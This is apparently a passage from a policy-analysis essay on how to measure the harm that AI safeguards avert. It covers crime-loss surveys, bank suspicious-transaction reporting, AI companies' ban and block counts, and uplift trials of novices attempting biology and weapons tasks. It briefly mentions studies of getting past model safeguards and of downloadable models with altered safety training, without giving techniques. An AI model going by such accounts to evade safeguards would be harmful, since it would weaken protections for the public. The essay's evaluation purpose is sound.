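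Any estimate of averted harm needs to treat the prevention figure separately. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that half of about $200 billion in security spending paid for cleaning up after attacks, which the business figure already includes. The remaining $100 billion is a real cost of cybercrime, but companies would keep paying most of it for some time after an AI safeguard reduced the number of attacks.

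Other well-known figures lie far outside the GovAI interval. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion of losses in 2024, from nearly 860,000 complaints. Most of these victims were American, and most victims never complain. If 10% of losses are reported to the FBI, and losses elsewhere are in proportion to GDP, the world total is about $630 billion. If 90% are reported, the total is $70 billion. The research firm Cybersecurity Ventures forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, which is 21 times GovAI's central figure. The security company eSentire published a similar figure, $9.5 trillion for 2024, which Lukosiute and colleagues list among the estimates with no published method. They add that security vendors may gain publicity from large figures.

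GovAI's estimate deserves more trust than the vendors' forecasts, mainly because readers can see each of its assumptions and change the ones they doubt, which they can't do with the $10.5 trillion figure.

### How one answer can add $10 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues prefer surveys to complaint records because a random sample includes victims who never told the police. But *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Herley and fellow Microsoft researcher Dinei Florêncio, describes a weakness in surveys about money that opinion surveys don't share.

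Suppose that researchers ask 1,000 people how much they lost to cybercrime, and one of them claims to have lost $50,000. The researchers then scale the average up to a population of 200 million:

$50,000 ÷ 1,000 × 200 million = $10 billion

That one answer adds $10 billion to the national estimate, even if the person was joking, typed too many zeros or later got the money back from a bank. In an opinion poll, one joke answer out of 1,000 can shift the result by only a tenth of a percentage point. Errors in reported losses also don't cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

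Even truthful survey answers can produce inaccurate estimates when a few people suffer most of the losses. In a hypothetical country of 200 million, one person in 10,000 loses $500,000 a year and everyone else loses nothing, so the true total is $10 billion. About nine out of ten surveys of 1,000 people would include no victims and estimate the total at zero. Nearly all the others would include one victim and estimate it at $100 billion. No single survey would come close to the true total, even though the surveys would be right on average.

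The British business survey may have this problem. It collected costs from fewer than 80 large businesses, defined as those with at least 250 employees, but some British companies have more than 100,000. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the average could depend heavily on whether one of these very large companies took part. Researchers who run such surveys can at least publish how much of the total comes from the few largest answers, and ask those respondents for proof.

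### Why $1 billion disappears in the total

Suppose a company's safeguards averted $1 billion of cybercrime last year. That could mean 100,000 people each kept $10,000, but it would be only 0.2% of GovAI's central estimate, which has a 90% interval $900 billion wide. In a survey of 10,000 people, about the size of the one behind the figure for individuals, one false report of a $50,000 loss would add $1 billion when the results are scaled to 200 million people.

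Some of the uncertainty matters less for comparisons over time. A survey that misses half of all losses every year can still show whether they are rising. Random errors don't cancel out in this way, because they change from year to year. A fall of $1 billion would be at least twice as large as the typical random error in the comparison only if each year's total were accurate to within about $350 million, or 0.07%. No estimate described above is nearly that accurate.

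Even perfect totals would not be enough to measure the harm that safeguards prevent. If cybercrime losses of $500 billion would have grown by 5% without the safeguards but grew by 4.8% with them, the new total would be $524 billion instead of $525 billion. The safeguards would have prevented $1 billion in losses, but observers would see only a $24 billion increase.

The same arithmetic applies to harm that AI adds. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that an increase of about 20% would add $100 billion in damage, a level at which some companies say they would need stronger protections. Thresholds of $10 billion and $1 billion correspond to increases of 2% and 0.2%. They conclude that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly, and suggest looking for other signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminals' forums and changes in whom fraud operations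 hire.

A company can make its effect easier to see by comparing it with a smaller total. If its safeguards mainly affect one type of scam that costs victims $5 billion a year, $1 billion of averted harm is 20% of the losses, and a good survey or a consistent set of complaints might detect it. This is the Joffe Trust's argument for single channels, and it has the same drawback. If scammers switch to a different type of fraud, the chosen total will fall even though the public is no better off, so someone also has to measure the most likely alternatives.

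### Harms that have never happened

A smaller total does not help with a harm that has no recorded cases, such as a mass-casualty attack planned with the help of an AI system. Years without an attack put only a loose upper limit on the annual risk. After four such years, the usual 95% upper limit is 53%, because even with a 53% chance of an attack each year, there would be a 5% chance of four years without one. After 30 years without an attack, the limit is still 9.5%.

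Analysts can get a longer record by counting similar events, but they have to decide which events are similar enough. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. An analyst studying all deadly biological attacks would count them, and one studying only attacks that kill thousands would not. Neither choice is wrong, but the narrower definition may leave no events from which to estimate a base rate.

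The remaining option is to ask people who know the subject. The question should specify the event, place, period and safeguards, just as a claim about averted harm should. Each expert should answer privately before hearing the others, so that nobody is swayed by the first confident estimate. They can then compare reasons and revise their answers. It also helps to ask them questions whose answers will soon be known, such as what next year's losses in the FBI's records will be, because experts who do badly on those questions deserve less weight. Doing well on them is only modest evidence that an expert can judge an event nobody has seen.

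Suppose that five experts put the annual chance of such an attack without a particular safeguard at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%. All the figures in this example are invented. The median is 0.2%, but the mean is about 1.3%, and the highest estimate accounts for nearly four-fifths of it. This is the same problem as the $50,000 survey answer, except that the expert's estimate can't be checked against records. An analyst who publishes only the mean is mostly repeating the most worried expert's opinion, but publishing only the median hides the possibility that this expert is right.

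It is better to publish all five answers, along with the exact question, how the organisers chose the experts and why the experts disagreed. The estimate of averted harm should then show how much it depends on which expert's answer is used. If the safeguard halves the risk, it averts 0.005 percentage points a year according to the least worried expert and 2.5 points according to the most worried, which is 500 times as much. Measuring more precisely whether the safeguard cuts the risk by 45% or 55% would barely narrow that gap.

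The summary should also give the number and its source in the same sentence, as in "Five specialists judged the annual chance to be between 0.01% and 5%, and no such attack has ever occurred." People who quoted Camdessus's range left out his caveat, even though he had put it right beside the range.

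## Counting reports, blocks and banned accounts

Base rates are hard to estimate, but a company can easily look up how many accounts it banned last year, and a bank can look up how many suspicious activity reports it sent. People often use such counts as proxies, which are countable things that stand in for the harm of interest. Banks have the longest experience with them. Italy's financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports, passed 18,823 of them to investigators in 2009 and 113,643 in 2020, according to figures collected by Aziani and Nazzari (2023), in *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?*

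A sixfold rise could mean that criminals laundered more money, that banks got better at spotting it, or that banks started reporting anything faintly odd to protect themselves, a practice American regulators call defensive filing. The total is consistent with all three, so judging whether the system works requires looking at what the reports contain and what happens to them.

### Why a bank might report everything

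American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so launderers split large deposits into smaller ones. Suspicious activity reports, which the United States added in 1996, have no such threshold. The definition of "suspicious" is deliberately vague so that criminals can't learn what triggers a report, but this also leaves banks unsure what to report. AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million for failing to file reports, but banks aren't fined for reporting honest customers. One such customer was Bob Dole, a former majority leader of the US Senate.

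*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how a profit-seeking bank would respond to these incentives. Each transaction has a probability α of being criminal. A bank that monitors a transaction gets a signal, either "suspicious" or "not suspicious", which is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, but it can't explain how suspicious the transaction is, because a short report can't convey everything the bank knows about a customer. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether there was a report. If it proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank.

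The chance that a flagged transaction is criminal is:

αδ ÷ (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

The top line is the share of all transactions that are both criminal and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that are flagged for any reason. Suppose that 1 transaction in 1,000 is criminal and the signal is 95% accurate (both illustrative figures):

0.00095 ÷ 0.0509 ≈ 1.9%

Among a million transactions, the bank flags 950 of the 1,000 criminal ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 legal ones. About 53 of every 54 flagged transactions are therefore legal, even though the signal is right 95% of the time. The reports are still useful, since a flagged transaction is almost 19 times as likely to be criminal as a transaction picked at random.

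The bank also has to decide what to do with transactions that it did not flag. Only about 1 in 19,000 of these is criminal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a report costs the bank $50 and the government catches 1% of unreported laundering. Reporting an unflagged transaction is worthwhile once the fine for a missed case exceeds:

$50 × 19,000 ÷ 1% = $95 million

If the fine is below that amount but high enough to make monitoring worthwhile, the bank reports only the transactions it finds suspicious. Above that amount, it reports all one million transactions. The number of reports rises almost twentyfold, and each report now has a 0.1% chance of involving a crime, the same as a transaction picked at random. Takáts calls this "crying wolf". Real banks have many degrees of suspicion instead of two, so their reports would gradually become less informative as fines rose.

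In the model, as fines rise from zero, prosecutions increase and then fall back to where they started, while the number of reports keeps rising. The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes, because governments investigate those crimes harder and a bank that misses one is more likely to be caught. In the example, if the government caught 10% of unreported laundering instead of 1%, a fine of $9.5 million would be enough to make the bank report everything. Takáts suggests lower fines, or a small fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of sending useless ones.

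### Testing the model in three countries

American data from around 2000 fit the model. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Fines also rose steeply, but federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, worried that banks were coming to see filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the transactions were suspicious.

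This evidence is suggestive, but prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities. Takáts rules out a fall in laundering by citing estimates that it stayed at about 8% of American GDP, but those estimates are of the same kind as the global totals that nobody has managed to verify.

The best evidence against the model comes from Italy. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied 736 banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. They compared how reporting changed at inspected banks and at similar uninspected banks. An inspection raised the number of reports by about 18%, mainly when the authorities followed it with disciplinary action. Reports that the Italian authority rated as high-risk also increased, whereas the extra reports should have been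 poor ones if banks had been crying wolf.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The authority rates a report when it analyses it, so a high rating is an informed opinion about a transaction, not a conviction. The researchers worked for the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit, which carry out the inspections they studied. The raw averages are also less encouraging than the main finding. Reports with high ratings fell from about 55% of the total before inspections to 47% afterwards, though these averages don't adjust for differences between banks.

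dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy between 2009 and 2012, after the country began relying more on banks' own judgement and less on fixed criteria. They concluded that banks probably reported more innocent transactions and missed fewer criminal ones. They had to infer the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody has a list of the launderers whom banks failed to notice.

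The Netherlands made a similar change, and the number of reports there fell while their quality improved. According to Gara and colleagues, Dutch supervisors relied more on educating banks than on harsh penalties. The Dutch case shows that a reporting system can avoid producing too many useless reports, but it also fits Takáts's explanation, since banks that fear fines less have less reason to report everything.

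The Italian inspections might fit the model too, because it predicts that some pressure improves reporting but too much ruins it. Italian banks may not have reached the point where more pressure starts to make reporting worse. The model is hard to refute unless someone says beforehand where that point is. The number of reports rises with pressure both before and after that point, so a count can't show whether the reports are getting more useful.

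### What happened to 900,000 reports

Aziani and Nazzari followed Italian reports further to see whether they helped the police. Italy's economic crime police analysed about 882,000 reports between 2009 and 2020, and set aside almost half as irrelevant at an early stage. About 1 report in 19 helped an existing investigation, and about 1 in 100 led to a new criminal case. Nearly nine out of ten of those new cases concerned crimes other than money laundering, such as fraud, tax evasion or loan-sharking.

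An anti-money-laundering system that catches fraudsters is still useful. But a government that used the number of reports to measure how much laundering it had prevented would be measuring a different crime most of the time. Reports passed to investigators rose by 504% over the period, while the number of people whom the police reported to prosecutors for laundering rose by 98%, from 1,161 to 2,300. From 2010 to 2014, the number of laundering investigations that began with a report fell from 143 to 66, even though the police opened more laundering investigations overall.

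Aziani and Nazzari suggest that the gap may exist because banks were sending weaker reports or because the police had too few staff to use good ones. In 2012 the police analysed about 17,000 reports and judged 71% of them relevant. In 2017, when they were clearing a backlog, they analysed about 147,000 and judged 19% relevant. Although the share fell, the number of relevant reports more than doubled, from about 12,000 to 28,000. Whether the police were better off depends on how much effort they spent on the 119,000 reports they judged irrelevant.

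Reports may also deter launderers, an effect that none of these figures would capture. Aziani and Nazzari cite an earlier study by dalla Pellegrina's group, which found that a 1% increase in reports relative to a province's economy was associated with a 0.31% fall in laundering cases recorded by the police. Recorded cases might have fallen because criminals stayed away, or because the police were too busy reading reports to find them.

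### From 690,000 bans to 11.4 million

AI companies' counts have the same problems, and there is less research on what produces them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

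| Period | Accounts banned | Rules named in Anthropic's description |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions |

The description of the banned-account count widened as the count doubled during 2025, so misuse did not necessarily double. The count now also covers people who break the terms of service or who use Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* confirms that the company bans accounts for these reasons. A student banned for signing up from an unsupported country counts the same in the total as someone banned for building ransomware.

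The wording did not change before the jump to 11.4 million, so that increase needs another explanation. Anthropic may have had more users, more automated sign-ups, stricter enforcement by region, better detection or more misuse. It publishes a single total, not broken down by reason, so outsiders can't tell which of these caused the increase. It also doesn't publish any measure of harm alongside the total.

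Anthropic does publish figures on appeals, which offer a partial check on mistaken bans. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 4% in the second half of 2024. The error rate across all bans is probably lower than 11%, which would mean about 1.2 million mistakes, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But many of them probably never do, so the total is likely higher than 42,000. The appeals therefore leave the error rate very uncertain.

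### What threat reports count

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports, which describe a small number of serious cases in detail. These reports are more informative than totals, but the companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. For comparison, Anthropic banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025. The report includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough information to study the attacker's techniques, so it leaves out banned hackers who left fewer traces, as well as hackers Anthropic never noticed.

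The victims described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report are mostly people and organisations that attackers harmed before Anthropic disrupted their operations. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic counts the operation as disrupted, and the ban may well have protected later victims. But the harm to those 200 customers occurred despite the safeguards, so it should not be counted as harm prevented. A longer list of disrupted operations could mean that a company is stopping more attacks or that more attackers are making substantial progress before it notices them.

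OpenAI's threat reports group accounts into operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes two clusters of accounts, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, describes two more. The October report includes a section on the impact of each operation, which is an improvement on a count alone. OpenAI sometimes reports that the impact was small. For example, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, says that a campaign built around a supposed think tank appeared to have reached relatively small audiences.

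A campaign's impact before a ban doesn't show how much harm the ban averted, because a campaign with a small audience might have stayed small or been about to grow. The harm averted also depends on what the operators were using the AI system for. In October's Russian case, they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using it to create material for the campaign. The ban counts as one operation disrupted, though it may have done little more than take away their help with those reports. Exposing the operation may have hurt it more.

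A count of bans records that someone lost access to one company's product, and what that person could do next is a separate question.

### A million blocks and 950 attackers

Bans usually follow some investigation, but classifiers block individual conversations automatically and in much larger numbers. Most flagged bank transactions are innocent because fraud is rare. This effect is far stronger for blocked conversations, because malicious ones are a much smaller share of the total.

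Suppose people have 1 billion conversations with an AI system, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier blocks 95% of the malicious conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones, a false-positive rate 50 times lower than in the banking example. It therefore blocks 950 malicious conversations and about 1 million harmless ones, so only about 1 in 1,050 blocked conversations is malicious.

If the company published the number of blocks, the total would reveal almost nothing about misuse:

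| Illustrative case | Malicious conversations | False-positive rate | Malicious blocked | Harmless blocked | Total blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.10% | 950 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,950 |
| Misuse doubles | 2,000 | 0.10% | 1,900 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,900 |
| Misuse stops | 0 | 0.10% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Classifier becomes slightly stricter | 1,000 | 0.11% | 950 | 1,100,000 | 1,100,950 |

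Total blocks rise by about 0.1% when misuse doubles, but by 10% when the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, even though the classifier stops no more attackers. The second increase is an example of proxy inflation, meaning growth in a proxy with no matching fall in harm. An engineer could cause it without any dishonesty by adjusting the classifier slightly after a week of bad press.

A second check makes the count more meaningful. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the harmless conversations that the classifier flags and confirm 90% of the malicious ones, about 10,000 harmless and 855 malicious conversations remain. About 1 in 13 is then malicious, instead of 1 in 1,050. The company should say which stage its published number comes from, because the same conversations could produce a count of 1 million before review or 11,000 after it.

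Any final estimate should include the harm that the extra million blocks do to honest users. In a count of blocks, they matter because they make it hard to see the 950 that might have prevented harm.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A count can also overstate the protection achieved so far, even when almost everything in it is real. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in software before attackers do. The Next Web reported that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. If the software's maintainers had fixed 500 of them so far (an invented figure), only 5% of the flaws counted would be fixed.

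Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until a maintainer writes a fix and users install it. Maintainers can fall behind, as the Italian police did in 2012, when they analysed only 28% of the reports they received. The share of flaws fixed should rise as maintainers catch up, so a low share early on doesn't mean the project has failed. But an estimate of averted harm made at that point should start from the 500 flaws fixed, not the 10,000 found.

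Even the 500 is an upper limit on how many of the fixed flaws attackers would have used, because a fix prevents an attack only if someone would otherwise have found and used the flaw. A company can make such a count more useful by publishing separate figures for flaws found, reported and fixed, because a single total of flaws found doesn't show how many were reported or fixed.

### Reading a random sample by hand

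The simplest way to find out what a count contains is to read a sample of the cases counted. Suppose a company's classifier flags 200,000 of 100 million conversations as possible fraud. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of those flagged and judge 300 to be fraud. The company can then estimate that about 60,000 of the flagged conversations were fraudulent, give or take 6,000. If it repeats this every quarter, it will notice when the number of flags rises only because the classifier has become stricter.

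The reviewers also have to sample unflagged conversations to learn what the classifier misses. Suppose they read 10,000 of these and find 4 cases of fraud. Scaled up to all 99.8 million unflagged conversations, this suggests that the classifier missed about 40,000 cases and caught 60% of all fraud. Because the estimate is based on only 4 cases, the true number missed could easily be anywhere from 11,000 to 102,000, which would put the detection rate anywhere from 85% down to 37%. The company can narrow the range by reading more of the conversations that the classifier almost flagged, where missed fraud is likely to be concentrated, and giving each of them less weight in the estimate.

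The reviewers should not know which conversations the classifier flagged, because people who expect to find fraud tend to find it. Having two people read some of the same conversations also helps. If they disagree on a third of those conversations, the sampling error greatly understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

Random samples work poorly for very rare misuse. In the example with a billion conversations, the classifier misses 50 malicious conversations among 999 million. A random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of them. A company that read 10,000 conversations about biology and found nothing would learn only that dangerous ones were uncommon, which it probably knew already. Planted tests are a better way to measure what a classifier misses when misuse is this rare.

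Sampling also requires records. According to The Next Web, when Anthropic accidentally left its biological-weapons classifiers off for contractors, the same setting turned off the logging of flagged conversations, so the company later had to use a model to search the raw transcripts. Staff checked conversations that the model flagged, which is a good way to find false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous conversations the model missed, someone would have to read a sample of those it passed as harmless.

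### Counting the same thing each time

A company can have good reasons to change what it counts, but it should then publish figures for at least one period under both the old and new definitions. For example, if Anthropic gave the number of usage-policy bans in each half of 2025, readers could see how much of the increase came from the other rules. Regulation can help by requiring companies to use the same form every time. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies figures reported on templates that the European Union prescribes, although the figures cover only certain features of Claude. Fixed templates remove one way for a count to grow without any change in behaviour, but they don't make the count a good proxy.

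The unit counted matters as much as the definition. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused one company, Alibaba, of using Claude's answers to train its own models, and attributed more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and 151 million exchanges to it. Banning all those accounts would add more than 3,500 to the number of bans but affect one organisation.

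Counting banned accounts can make a weak safeguard look strong. If a company bans 100 scammers and none of them returns, it has banned 100 accounts. If each scammer instead comes back nine times under new names and is banned each time, the company has banned 1,000 accounts, even though the scams went on for longer. A count of unique people would be 100 in both cases, and a count of returns would show that the bans were not working.

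Companies can link accounts through payment details, devices and patterns of behaviour, but the links are uncertain because family members share computers and careful criminals avoid reusing anything that would connect their accounts. Some accounts belong to someone other than the attacker. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a victim's key for using AI models and ran attacks with it for about three weeks. A sensible disclosure would give the number of accounts and a range for the number of people or groups behind them.

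### Grading by severity

Even a count of unique people gives a teenager who asks for help with a fake ID the same weight as a gang that steals from hospitals. Grading cases by severity can show whether the serious ones are increasing. OpenAI rated October's Russian influence operation as Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Anthropic rated 33% of the hackers in its study as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and 56% in the next six months.

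That increase may be real, but it could also come from a change in which cases Anthropic selected. For instance, as attackers used AI for more of their work, the company might have gathered enough detail to include more of the dangerous cases. It could test this by grading a random sample of all its hacking bans from each half-year. The graders should use the same written criteria throughout and not know which period a case came from.

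The criteria also have to track danger, and some obvious ones don't. Security analysts have traditionally judged attackers partly by how many techniques they use. Anthropic found that the least skilled hackers in its cases used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, because AI systems now supply techniques that people used to have to learn. A state-sponsored spying operation that the company disrupted in November 2025 used 30, about the same number as in many of its medium-risk cases. Yet Claude needed human input at only a few key moments of the attack, and Anthropic's grading system gave the operation the maximum score of 100.

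## Working out what a blocked user could have done

A severity grade describes what someone asked for or did. Blocking a request prevents harm only if the person meant harm, could have used the answer, and had no other tool that would have worked as well.

Suppose that a company's reviewers confirm 1,000 blocked requests as dangerous, each from a different person, and that 100 of these people meant harm. With the answer, 5% of the 100 would have succeeded, but 3% succeed anyway with the next-best tool. On these invented figures, blocking averted:

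100 × (5% − 3%) = 2 harms

The difference in brackets is called uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what the other available tools allow. The company's records contain some evidence about the 100, but evidence about the 5% and the 3% has to come from elsewhere.

### Reading intent from a conversation

A student writing an essay about ransomware may ask the same question as a criminal planning to use it. Reviewers can look for other signs of intent, such as whether the person named a target, kept rewording the question after refusals or opened new accounts. These signs are easier to find in fraud, where a request may include a fake bank's web address, than in biology, where an attacker's early questions could come from a textbook.

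Users' statements about themselves are weaker evidence. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* shows that if attackers can copy whatever a harmless user would say, a system that gives harmless users useful answers must also give attackers some help. The paper suggests using a trusted credential that is hard to copy and predicts what its holder will do with the answer. Reviewers who try to judge intent afterwards have the same problem as the system, because they are reading the same conversation.

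Some alarming requests come from people whose job is to make them, including nearly all those flagged in Anthropic's contractor review. The share must be far lower among the public, but academics and journalists also test safeguards, so a company should remove the testers it can identify before estimating anything.

The intent behind many requests will remain unclear. If reviewers of the 1,000 requests found clear signs of bad intent in 50, a harmless explanation in 700 and neither in the other 250, then between 50 and 300 people meant harm. At an uplift of 2 percentage points, blocking averted between 1 and 6 harms.

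### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign some people to use both AI and the internet and others to use the internet alone, give everyone the same task, and compare how many succeed. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should have similar skill and patience on average, so researchers can attribute a large enough difference in success to the AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a real biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Together, the tasks modelled how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they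 had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

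The trial had only nine successes in total, so its estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

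AI seemed to help a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no effect. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn this extra progress into a finished product.

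Newer models could produce a different result. The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues point out that later systems built for biology make fewer of these errors. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People who have used chatbots for years, or who have software that automates part of the laboratory work, might get more out of the models. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case, but they also gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

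### Trials at a desk

AI appears to help novices more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were about as old as those in the laboratory trial. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

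Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The trial was also less rigorous than the laboratory one, because ten of the participants alternated between AI and the internet in a fixed pattern and were not randomly assigned.

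Almost 90% of the participants with access to AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because some participants may never have asked anything that a safeguard would block.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial, led by Amazon, in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Some had a model and others had only a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with a model. Model-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions that the specialists rated as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed uplift only for radiological attacks.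 A company that counts every expert-sounding answer it blocks as a prevented harm will therefore overestimate what its safeguards achieve.

Gupta and colleagues also had one group write a plan without the model and then improve it with the model on a second day. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement may be partly due to the extra day.

### How many people a trial needs

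Most behavioural research is designed mainly to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that uplift trials should instead give priority to avoiding missed dangers, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than worrying about a safe one. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a concern and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

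By the standard formula, researchers would need about 1,050 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is seven times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and eight weeks of laboratory time for each participant would be very expensive. An easier task with a higher success rate would require fewer people, but researchers would learn less about the hard task.

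When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a limit set in advance. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting. The laboratory trial rules out a fivefold increase in success but not a doubling. For weapons that could kill thousands, a fivefold limit seems too lenient, since doubling the success rate would double the expected deaths.

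They also recommend testing the AI on its own. In the desk trial, the models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Uplift could therefore grow without any new model, as people get better at using existing ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. Ratios make it easy to compare different tasks, but estimating averted harm requires the difference between the two rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase that adds 4 successes per 1,000 attempts, while a rise from 20% to 30% is a 1.5-fold increase that adds 100.

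### When the next-best tool works as well

If people in the trials succeed as often without AI as with it, blocking AI averts little harm. Taken at face value, the laboratory result means that blocking this kind of help from mid-2025 models would not have stopped any novices, because they did just as well with the internet. A company can't tell the public that its model gives no uplift and also claim that blocking the model's answers averted a lot of harm.

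This applies only to people and tasks like those in the trial. A trained biologist might get more out of the same models. Monitoring can also avert harm when the AI provides no uplift, for instance if a conversation leads the police to someone who would have carried out an attack with or without it.

Ordinary resources can be good substitutes for AI. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In one of the desk trial's task sets, all participants received the key research paper, and those with AI scored 53% on average, compared with 58% for those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that access to the paper eliminated the advantage of using AI, but they also mistakenly left out part of the instructions for that task.

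A user blocked by one company can now also turn to other AI systems. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 downloadable models with altered safety training, downloaded tens of millions of times. Downloads don't show how much those models would help an attacker, but they mean the internet alone is no longer the right comparison for a single company's safeguards. Hong and colleagues barred their internet group from using any AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, so they measured uplift relative to a world without generative AI.

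A trial could include a third group that uses the best model anyone can download. Suppose that 3% of people succeed with the internet, 5% with the downloadable model and 6% with the company's model without safeguards (all illustrative). The company's model gives an uplift of 3 percentage points over the internet, but blocking people from using it lowers their success rate by only 1 point if they all switch to the downloadable model.

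When substitutes have safeguards of their own, adding together companies' estimates of the harm they prevent can count the same harm twice. Suppose two companies offer equally good models, and criminals would commit 10 more frauds a year if either company dropped its safeguards. If both dropped them, there would still be only 10 more frauds, because the criminals need only one of the models. Each company can truthfully claim to prevent 10 frauds a year, but a regulator who added the claims together would get 20 instead of 10.

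### From testers' hours to averted harm

Clymer and colleagues treat safeguards as a delay, and their uplift model estimates how much harm the delay prevents. It has three main inputs:

- The delay comes from paid testers, who try to get answers to a set of harmful requests written by specialists. The developer records how long they take, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards).
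- A curve shows how a novice's chance of success grows with the time spent on an attempt. Specialists draw one curve for people without the AI and another for people with the bare model.
- A distribution shows how long people will persist before they give up.

The model then calculates the expected harm in each world:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

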